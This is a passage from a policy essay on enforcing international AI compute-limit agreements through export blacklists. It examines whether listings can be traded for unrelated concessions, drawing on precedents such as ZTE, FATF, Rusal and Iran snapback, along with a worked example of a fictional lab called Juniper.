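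Participating countries, not the organisation, would impose penalties. They would pass laws against importing products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Civil aviation works similarly. The US Federal Aviation Administration investigates whether other countries meet international safety standards, and can ban the airlines of those that don't.

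Trager and colleagues suggest making such laws a condition of the certificate. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort that each government would rather leave to the others, but under this arrangement a government would need to make an effort to avoid punishing one. However, if an important market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

If a single lab broke the rules, its own government would have to punish it. Other countries would cut off trade only if the organisation withdrew the whole country's certificate. Even if the organisation later restored the certificate, the country might still not get chips. Trager and colleagues treat certification as probably necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, because exporting countries already restrict them for other reasons. The United States could therefore keep a Chinese lab on the Entity List even after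 the organisation had certified China.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI because it fears human extinction, has published a much stricter draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese lab DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a declared facility.

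The draft would normally let members buy AI chips from one another and bar non-members from buying any. A council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. If it found a violation, it could require the offender to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. But it presumably couldn't find either country in violation without that country's consent.

A member with credible evidence of a violation could also act alone. The draft allows sabotage and even military strikes as a last resort, normally after milder steps such as trade restrictions and visa bans. The United States would probably impose the trade restrictions through BIS, and could lift them whenever it liked, because the draft has no rule for ending them. By contrast, a country that uses sabotage or strikes has to state publicly what would make it stop, and has to stop once the members certify that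 the dangerous activity has ended.

China might not accept either proposal. Its foreign ministry said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). Beijing would also have good reason to resist an agreement that let American officials alone decide how long a Chinese lab stayed on a blacklist.

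### Why trading might undermine an agreement

Like other export rules, a listing deters a lab only if the lab expects to be listed and to stay listed, and past trades weaken that expectation. If the United States used the same list and officials to enforce an AI agreement, labs would expect it to trade those listings too.

The organisation of the AI talks supports that last step. In 2024 the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. The same round covered tariff cuts and extending the tariff truce. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the incident channel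 then came out of a summit that also dealt with coal, rare earths and the truce. A senior minister responsible for all these issues can easily trade one for another, but can probably also get more done on AI than a specialist could.

Unless the agreement changed the Entity List's procedures, a lab that BIS had listed for breaking a computing limit would come off the list through the same process as any other firm. The same officials would handle its case, though they wouldn't have to treat it like the others.

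### The home government's part

Supporters of an agreement can answer that the main punishment would come from a lab's own government rather than a foreign blacklist, since both proposals require each government to stop its own labs. A Chinese lab has more to fear from Beijing, which could shut its data centres, than from BIS. If Beijing wanted the limit to work, Chinese labs would mostly obey it, even if Washington were willing to give up its whole blacklist in exchange for soybean purchases.

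The blacklist matters when a lab's home government doesn't punish a violation, but that is also when the government is most likely to bargain on the lab's behalf. Suppose home governments punish eight violators out of ten, protect the other two, and keep one of those two off the list. Only one violator in ten escapes overall, but a lab that knows its government will protect it has an even chance of escaping. The labs with the closest ties to the state would know they had this protection, and they may also have the most AI chips. A tradable list might therefore be good enough for ordinary labs but not for a national champion.

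### Relief as a reason to sign

A government may also need to offer relief to get an agreement at all. For China, the most attractive part of the institute's draft might be the presumption that members can buy one another's chips. To offer that, the United States would have to bargain away its China-wide chip controls before the treaty could begin. China would also have to believe the relief would last, or it would have little reason to let inspectors into its data centres.

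This kind of bargain need not weaken deterrence, because the concession addresses the reason for the restriction. If the United States fears what Chinese labs might do with its chips, and China lets inspectors see what the labs do with them, selling the chips becomes less dangerous. A shipment of gallium wouldn't reduce that danger. The argument is weaker for a lab that BIS listed over surveillance in Xinjiang. Delisting it because China signed an AI treaty would be a political exchange, much like the delisting of the police laboratory.

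Speed also matters more for AI than for most goods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if a lab used ten times the permitted computation, labs that obeyed the limit could match its model in about two years. If a trade truce delayed the lab's listing for one year, half of that lead would already have passed. The treaty would also restrict research to slow this progress, and if that worked, the lead would last longer. Even so, holding off on listing a violator would probably do more harm to an AI agreement than delisting one early.

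### Would governments sell an exemption?

The listings that Washington has traded or withheld so far did not involve breaches of an AI treaty. Governments that had signed one to prevent human extinction might refuse to grant exemptions whatever they were offered in return, in which case labs would be foolish to count on a rescue like ZTE's.

The American record on AI is not very encouraging, but decisions made without an agreement are a poor guide to how Washington would enforce one. Washington held back DeepSeek's listing and was slow to list Megaspeed. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president who signed a limit on AI would presumably have changed his mind about that.

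An AI agreement would be harder to enforce against small breaches than large ones. A training run 20% over the limit would probably hurt nobody, while a shortage of Chinese magnets could close car factories within weeks. An official could believe that superintelligent AI might kill everyone and still decide that this breach was not worth a trade war, and the next breach might look just as minor.

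### Chips from other suppliers

If a lab can buy good chips at home, an American listing will not hurt it much, whether or not the listing can be bargained away. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne. Huawei still can't make enough AI chips for the Chinese market. Losing American chips would hurt for now, but an agreement meant to last for decades could not rely on that continuing.

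An import ban like the one Trager and colleagues propose shuts a country's AI products out of foreign markets, so it doesn't depend on who makes the chips. But it would do little to a lab that earned most of its money at home, and software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods.

A listing also leaves a lab with the chips and models it already has. Taking those away would require inspectors on site and a government willing to let them in.

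### A lab over the limit

If a fictional lab called Juniper breaks the limit set by an AI agreement, officials who reserve the blacklist for that agreement will list Juniper, as they would any lab that broke the limit. They will remove it only in return for steps that deal with the breach. If the list were open to trade, they could also remove Juniper in return for an unrelated diplomatic concession.

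The agreed limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and Juniper wants to train a model with ten times as much. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit, so Juniper would need about 1,300 to train its model in three months. The chips would cost about $40 million at 2025 prices. Shell companies in several countries could buy them in small lots and send them to an undeclared data centre.

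Juniper expects to earn an extra $3 billion from the model. It puts the chance that American officials will trace the chips at 40%, and a lasting listing would cost it $10 billion. If the list is reserved, Juniper's expected loss is $4 billion, which is more than it would gain, so it should obey. If the list is open to trade and Juniper's government has an even chance of preventing the listing, the expected loss falls to $2 billion, and Juniper can expect to profit from the breach.

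Suppose Juniper goes ahead and gets caught. Its home country refines most of the world's gallium, and its government offers the United States a year of generous export licences in return for not listing Juniper.

| | If the list is open to trade | If the list is reserved for the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper | Keeps its model and its suppliers | Loses its American suppliers until it deals with the breach |
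| Other labs in its country | Look for protection from their own ministry | See that the ministry couldn't protect Juniper |
| Labs elsewhere | Press their governments to relax the limit | Have less to complain about |
| Juniper's government | Saves the lab and gives up some leverage over gallium | Has to accept the listing, retaliate or leave the agreement |
| US government | Gets the gallium and probably more breaches later | Gets no extra gallium and may lose some |

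The other labs in Juniper's country can't all count on a rescue, because their government has a limited amount of gallium to offer. The government would probably save its favourite and let BIS list the rest. A small lab might therefore keep obeying the agreement while losing customers to Juniper, which would be hard to justify to its engineers.

The American government's decision would be difficult too. Suppose the licences are worth $5 billion to American factories and each further breach would do the United States $3 billion of harm. A listing would make Juniper's next model harder to train, but Juniper would still have the model it had just finished. Taken alone, the trade looks good. But if it encourages even two more labs to break the limit, it costs $6 billion and leaves the United States worse off. Officials would know the value of the gallium within weeks but could only guess at the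 number of future breaches. They might well choose the gallium even if they had sincerely promised not to.

A reserved list could also cause the agreement to collapse. If Juniper is its country's leading lab, the government may leave the treaty rather than accept the listing, and other countries may follow. If listing Juniper created a 30% chance of a collapse that would cost the United States $50 billion, the expected cost would be $15 billion. That is far more than the harm from a few breaches, so trading the listing away would be the better choice. But Juniper's government would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the risk, and if threatening to leave worked once, it would probably do so again.

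Even if the list is reserved, Juniper could still get off it by giving up the chips, deleting the model and accepting inspectors with access as wide as ZTE's coordinator had. Its government could help by closing the data centre. A gallium licence would not count, because it wouldn't make another secret training run less likely.

### Listing a lab that obeyed

Officials could also misuse the list by adding a lab that had obeyed the agreement. If Juniper had kept to the limit, the United States might still list it, citing some suspicious chip purchases, to demand gallium in exchange for delisting it. Juniper would have opened its data centres to inspectors and lost its suppliers anyway. Other labs would see that obeying the limit protected them less than they had thought.

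Juniper's government would then have a reason to doubt the next American accusation, even a true one, and an excuse to ignore it. It would also be warier of inspectors, because their reports could help a rival government choose which lab to list. The incident channel, which is useful only if governments send warnings, could also suffer. A government that reports an accident at one of its labs gives the other side possible grounds for a listing, and if it expects that listing to come up in tariff negotiations, it may prefer to say nothing.

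The proposals offer limited protection against such abuse. Under the institute's draft, Juniper's government could complain to the council, where the United States could block any decision. The draft requires the council to review whether each act of sabotage or military strike was necessary and proportionate, but it requires no such review of the trade restrictions that precede them. Trager and colleagues want a balanced governing board, partly so that nobody can use the organisation for political ends. That might protect a country's certificate, but it would not stop another government from listing a firm on its own authority.

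A clear case of Washington listing an innocent firm purely for leverage is hard to find. China came closer to doing this in June 2026, when it listed 10 American companies in retaliation for the Pentagon's list.

China may soon have similar powers over AI itself. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to an AsiaOne report that month, the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app. Under an AI agreement, China could use such controls to keep dangerous technology from countries that had refused to join. It could also withhold licences from an American company that had broken no rule, to get something else from Washington. That threat would probably be weak at first, because the draft exempts technology that is already public, including models that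 Chinese labs have released for anyone to download.

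## Ways to allow delisting without putting it up for trade

A firm has no reason to reform if it will stay on the list whatever it does, and it has little to fear from being listed if its government can get it removed in exchange for any concession.

Let *a* be the chance that a listed firm is delisted if it reforms, and *b* the chance if it doesn't. If delisting is worth *W* to the firm, reforming gains it (*a* − *b*) × *W*, before the cost of reform. Suppose *W* is $6 billion and reform would cost $2 billion. If the listing is permanent, *a* and *b* are both zero, so the firm gains nothing by reforming. If its government can get it delisted half the time regardless of its conduct, both are 0.5 and the firm again gains nothing. But if officials delist 90% of reformed firms and only 10% of unreformed ones, reforming gains the firm $4.8 billion, which is more than it costs, so the firm should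 reform.

Officials can promise not to bargain over delisting or denial orders, but they can later change their minds. In April 2018 the Commerce Department called ZTE's ban unrelated to trade, and four weeks later Trump tied it to a trade deal. Governments have tried at least five ways of making such promises harder to break.

### Published criteria and outside inspectors

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a body of about 40 members including the United States and China, keeps a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. According to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), each listed country has committed to fix specific deficiencies by agreed dates. Once a country has largely carried out its plan, FATF sends a team to check that the reforms work in practice, and the members then decide whether to remove it. The New Zealand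 Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the members removed Algeria and Namibia for completing their plans and added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

Pakistan was a harder test because its rival India is a FATF member. FATF put Pakistan on the list in June 2018 with a plan of 27 items. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of them, but FATF kept it on the list and added a second plan with seven more. The next month India's foreign minister boasted to party colleagues that India's efforts had kept Pakistan there. While on the list, Pakistan convicted Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. India and the United States accuse him of planning the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Pakistan finished both plans, and FATF removed it in October 2022 after inspectors visited. Politics may have delayed the removal, but Pakistan still got off the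 list by doing what FATF had asked.

No single president can trade away a place on the grey list, partly because much of the harm comes from banks and investors around the world. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The main drawback is that the process is slow, and it took Pakistan more than four years. A country can also pass the required laws without reducing money laundering very much.

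BIS could publish a similar plan for each listed firm, but it would first have to tell the firm why it was listed. Moloney (2025), in a law review comment, argues that the End-User Review Committee should give listed parties fact-based justifications. CSIS suggests that Washington and Beijing negotiate standards for listing and delisting. Such criteria would help a firm that had resold chips, because it could stop, but would do little for a chipmaker listed because its products are useful to an army, unless it stopped making them. If American officials alone judged whether a firm had met the criteria, a president could still press them to approve one that had not.

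### Laws that restrict removal

Congress restricted Huawei's removal from the Entity List in Section 1260I of the defence authorisation act for 2020. Before removing the company, the commerce secretary must certify to Congress that it has "sufficiently resolved or settled" the charges behind its listing and any other charges of violating US sanctions. The secretary must also certify that regulations protect American telecoms networks and that Commerce has reduced Huawei's other threats to national security as far as possible. The House had passed a certification requirement and the Senate had not, according to Inside Defense. The negotiators kept the requirement and added regular reports on licences for sales to Huawei.

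On paper, trade concessions such as soybean purchases can't meet these conditions. But the secretary works for the president, and Congress doesn't vote on the certificate. If a president pardoned Huawei, a willing secretary could argue that the pardon had resolved the charges. Section 1260I also doesn't limit licences, and within a year and a half of its passage BIS had approved licences worth about $61 billion. No president is known to have tried to delist Huawei since the section passed, so the certificate remains untested.

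For Russia, Congress instead passed a law in 2017 requiring the president to notify it before lifting important sanctions and usually to wait 30 days. Congress can block the move by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

In April 2018 the Treasury sanctioned the Russian billionaire Oleg Deripaska and the companies he controlled, including the aluminium producer Rusal and its parent, En+. Rusal made around 6% of the world's aluminium, and the metal's price rose by more than a quarter within two weeks. The Treasury repeatedly extended licences that let customers keep dealing with Rusal. In December it told Congress that it planned to lift the sanctions on the companies but not on Deripaska.

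Deripaska agreed to cut his stake in En+ from about 70% to just under 45% and to vote no more than 35% of the shares. He could not take cash for the shares he gave up. En+ accepted a 12-member board on which eight directors had to be independent and half had to be American or British. Rusal replaced its chairman and accepted a majority of independent directors. Both companies agreed to report regularly to the Treasury, and neither paid a fine. The New York Times later reported, citing a confidential document, that the deal also relieved Deripaska of hundreds of millions of dollars of debt and that he and his allies would still own most of En+.

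On 16 January 2019 the Senate voted 57 to 42 to move towards blocking the delisting. Eleven Republicans joined the Democrats, but they needed 60 votes. The next day the House voted 362 to 53 against the delisting, to no effect, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions on 27 January. Even 60 votes in the Senate would probably not have stopped the delisting, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

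The Rusal deal seems to have addressed the reason for the listing rather than traded delisting for something unrelated. The Treasury had sanctioned the companies because Deripaska controlled them, and he gave up at least formal control. A majority in each chamber of Congress still opposed the removal. They may have been right that Deripaska kept too much influence, but the episode suggests that congressional review stops unpopular deals, whether or not what the government gets in return relates to the firm's conduct.

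Legal restrictions can also outlast the behaviour they punish. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974 denied normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Russians could leave fairly freely from the early 1990s, and from 1994 American presidents certified that Russia complied. This gave Russia normal terms provisionally, but Congress did not exempt it permanently until 2012. In Pauly's terms, Congress had made its promise of relief much less believable than the punishment.

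### Snapback

Snapback lets a government lift a measure early without giving up the power to restore it. The best-known example is in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The UN Security Council ended its sanctions on Iran, but any country in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

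The United States tried to use this procedure in August 2020, but it had left the deal two years earlier, and 13 of the Council's 15 members rejected its claim that it was still a participant. France, Germany and the United Kingdom tried again on 28 August 2025. They offered a delay if Iran resumed talks with Washington, let inspectors back into its nuclear sites and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. On 19 September, only four Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay got the same four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

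The procedure worked as its designers intended, except that Russia and China called the result invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions. It also hadn't stopped Iran from exceeding the deal's limits since 2019. The Europeans waited six years to use it, until less than two months before their power to restore the sanctions would expire. They had reason to wait, because restoring the sanctions would bring back every UN sanction at once and probably end what was left of the deal. A government may be unwilling to carry out a threat that large over anything less than a disaster.

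Snapback also protected only the side lifting sanctions. When the United States left the deal in 2018, international inspectors had been reporting that Iran was complying. The United States reimposed its sanctions anyway, and Iran could not force it to restore the relief and could only stop complying as well.

For a company, snapback could work through the committee's voting rules. BIS could delist a firm on condition that if any one agency declared a breach, the listing would return after 30 days unless every other agency objected. That would make early release safer for the United States, but it would not stop officials from granting the release in return for soybean purchases or ignoring a breach during trade talks.

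The firm could also use the time to prepare. In a letter quoted in Nextgov's *Dem senators take umbrage with new China tech trade* (2025), Democratic senators warned that suspending the Affiliates Rule would give affiliates of listed firms a year to restructure so that the rule no longer covered them when it came back. Selling a 1% stake can be enough to take an affiliate outside the rule.

### Suspended penalties

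With a suspended penalty, a firm keeps trading but knows what it will lose if it offends again. The $400 million that ZTE has in escrow is one example. The Bureau of Industry and Security can collect all or part of that sum, which helps because officials may hesitate to impose a huge penalty for a small breach.

A case against the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson shows how this works when trade talks don't interfere. In 2019 Ericsson paid about $1 billion to settle American charges that it had bribed officials in several countries. Prosecutors suspended the criminal charges on condition that it cooperated. In October 2021 they told Ericsson that it had broken the agreement by failing to hand over documents. They did follow through on the charges, though it took well over a year. In March 2023 Ericsson agreed to plead guilty to the original charges and pay another $207 million.

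BIS was quicker with ZTE, activating the suspended ban nearly six weeks after ZTE admitted it had lied. Trump then had BIS lift the ban. A suspended penalty therefore lets officials act quickly against a firm, but it does not stop a president from trading the penalty away. It also works only on firms with assets within reach and something to gain from a settlement, so BIS could not easily use one against a shell company or a firm that expects to stay on the list permanently.

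### A reserved list with its own decision-maker

Governments could instead keep a separate list for breaches of one agreement and leave removal decisions to someone who has no other business with the listed party's government. The UN Security Council has done something like this with its sanctions list for Al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

Since 2010 an independent ombudsperson has reviewed requests for removal from that list. The ombudsperson gathers information from governments, interviews the person and recommends whether to keep the listing. Since 2011, anyone recommended for removal has come off the list after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep the listing or one of them refers the case to the full Council. The Saudi businessman Yassin Qadi came off this way in 2012 after more than a decade on the list. Most of the roughly 100 requests decided by the early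 2020s ended in removal, and the committee had apparently never overruled a recommendation for removal.

The Council can still bypass the ombudsperson. In November 2025 it voted, on an American proposal, to delist Ahmed al-Sharaa, who once led Al-Qaeda's branch in Syria and became the country's president after Bashar al-Assad fell. Four days later he met Trump at the White House. There were good arguments for dealing with him, but the vote suggests that governments leave ordinary cases to an independent reviewer and decide the important ones themselves.

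The Council also never gave the ombudsperson authority over its Iran or North Korea lists, where governments had more to bargain over. The ombudsperson relies on governments for evidence, much of it secret, so the quality of a recommendation depends on what they choose to share.

A reserved list for AI labs that break a computing limit would face similar problems. It would make the gallium trade in the Juniper example harder, because inspectors would have to certify that Juniper had dealt with the breach. But a lab might also be on the Entity List for another reason, in which case removal from the reserved list would bring it little relief. Creating and staffing the list could also take governments years.

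Congress has considered a narrower list. According to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), a House bill on the theft of American AI models would create a public list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers", meaning those who copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. Firms on it would become eligible for the Entity List and for financial sanctions, so they could end up on lists that officials already use as bargaining chips.

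### How the devices compare

| Device | Does it keep release possible? | Does it block unrelated trades? | Can a determined president get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria, judged by inspection | Yes, if the target is able to meet them | Largely, if outsiders do the judging | Not alone at FATF, but easily if his own officials judge |
| Certification, as for Huawei | In theory | It blocks removal but not licences | Yes, with a cooperative secretary |
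| Congressional review, as for Rusal | Yes | Only if Congress has the votes | Yes, unless two-thirds of both chambers oppose him |
| Snapback | Yes, and it makes early release safer | No | Yes, by ignoring a breach |
| Suspended penalty | Yes | No | Yes, by waiving it |
| Reserved list | Yes, on fixed conditions | Mostly | Yes, but he may need other governments' votes |

Of the measures in the table, outside judges make the most difference. Snapback and suspended penalties mainly help against a firm that might cheat after its release, which is a separate problem from a government using the release as a bargaining chip.

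All five approaches regulate how a firm gets off a list, so they do little about forbearance, where officials quietly decide not to list a firm in the first place. Addressing that would require a duty to publish such decisions.

### Bills of 2025 and 2026

No bill before Congress in those years appears to forbid the president to exchange export controls for trade concessions. The closest is a bill two House Democrats introduced in August 2025, after Trump said he would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. It would stop the government from charging fees for export licences, according to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. The bill would ban payments from American companies, so a deal to relax controls in return for Chinese minerals would remain legal.

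Congress has come closer to forcing publication, but only in a bill that has not become law. The House Rules Committee (2024) posted a version that would have required a Commerce official to implement the End-User Review Committee's decisions "immediately". The *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (2026), as Representative Ann Wagner introduced it in March, was weaker. It would require a vote within 30 days of a proposal, which BIS's regulations already require, but it says only that the official "may implement" the result, so DeepSeek's listing could still wait. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Export Control Enforcement and Enhancement Act* (2026), which records no vote by the full House. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly introduced a companion bill on 18 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn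 proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List*. The Senate text also says "may implement".

Even a strict deadline might only move the delay to an earlier stage. Both bills would let the committee postpone a vote if all its members agreed, which they might do under a president who wanted a truce. Officials could also avoid proposing listings.

Other bills would write particular controls into law. The Stop Shells Act would do so for the 50% ownership test, so BIS could no longer suspend the test on its own authority. Opponents also tried to overturn the suspension directly. In a letter published by Senator Ron Wyden's office, senators told the administration that "you have traded it away". A resolution to cancel the suspension followed in March 2026, and senators forced it out of committee by petition in April, according to Congress Docket's *A joint resolution providing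 for congressional disapproval* (2026). The resolution does not appear to have received a vote since then.

That resolution could have been an unusually strong constraint on BIS. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency whose rule Congress cancels may not issue another in substantially the same form without new legislation, so BIS would probably have lost the power to suspend the Affiliates Rule again. But Trump could have vetoed the resolution, and BIS has since replaced the suspension that the resolution targeted with the extension to January 2027.

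Bills on AI chips differ in what happens if Congress does nothing. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), it would require notice to Congress before sales of advanced chips to adversaries and give lawmakers 30 days to object, as with arms sales. If they did nothing, the sale could go ahead. Under a stricter bill described by congress.wiki, most sales of advanced AI chips to China would need a joint resolution for each shipment, so inaction would block them. If the 2017 Russia law had required Congress's approval in the same way, 57 senators opposed to delisting Rusal would have been more than enough to keep it under sanctions.

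Some of these measures could soon become law. In July 2026 lawmakers added three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, as Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congress had not finished the defence bill by then, and such measures can be dropped late in the process. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, passed the Senate but was left out of the final package, according to Lawfare.

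Disclosure has advanced further. A 2025 law requires annual reports to Congress on licence applications. The reports must give the applicant, end user, value and decision, according to Baker McKenzie's *US President Set to Sign Export Control Transparency Act into Law*. In November 2026 Mast used an existing power to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Neither measure requires BIS to reveal listings it has approved but not published.

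### What discretion has gained

Negotiators can fairly object that they can't know in advance what they will need to trade. When China cut off rare earths in 2025, factories needed them within weeks, and a president who had to wait for inspectors or Congress would have had less to offer. Nextgov reports that the autumn deal also covered fentanyl and Chinese tariffs on American farm goods. The Iran deal also depended on presidential discretion, because Obama could lift many American sanctions only by using waivers Congress had written into them.

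The United States listed Sudan as a state sponsor of terrorism in 1993 and removed it in December 2020, after a revolution had overthrown the government whose conduct had led to the listing. To get off the list, Sudan paid $335 million to compensate victims of attacks that included the 1998 bombings of two American embassies. It also agreed to normalise relations with Israel, though its prime minister had asked Washington to keep that question separate. The compensation addressed the reason for the listing. Recognition of Israel was an extra that Washington got because it was free to ask. Sudan's fragile transitional government had little popular mandate for it, and Sudan and Israel never completed the process.

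Such a trade went badly with North Korea. President George W. Bush took it off the terrorism list in October 2008 to rescue an agreement on inspecting its nuclear programme. By December the talks had broken down because North Korea would not put the inspection terms in writing. It tested a nuclear weapon in May 2009, but the United States didn't put it back on the list until 2017.

FDD Action argues that restrictions in law would strengthen American negotiators by setting a floor that Beijing could not bargain below. Thomas Schelling argued more generally in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who plainly can't concede something may get better terms on everything else. Such a constraint helps only if the other side would rather accept a deal without the concession than have no deal. If Beijing had insisted on suspending the Affiliates Rule in October 2025, a president unable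 to suspend it might have got no rare earths.

A president barred from trading one measure can also trade another. Trump left Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and offered licences instead. If Congress barred presidents from trading delistings, the next bargain might involve licences, withheld listings or a criminal case, which are harder for outsiders to observe than a delisting.
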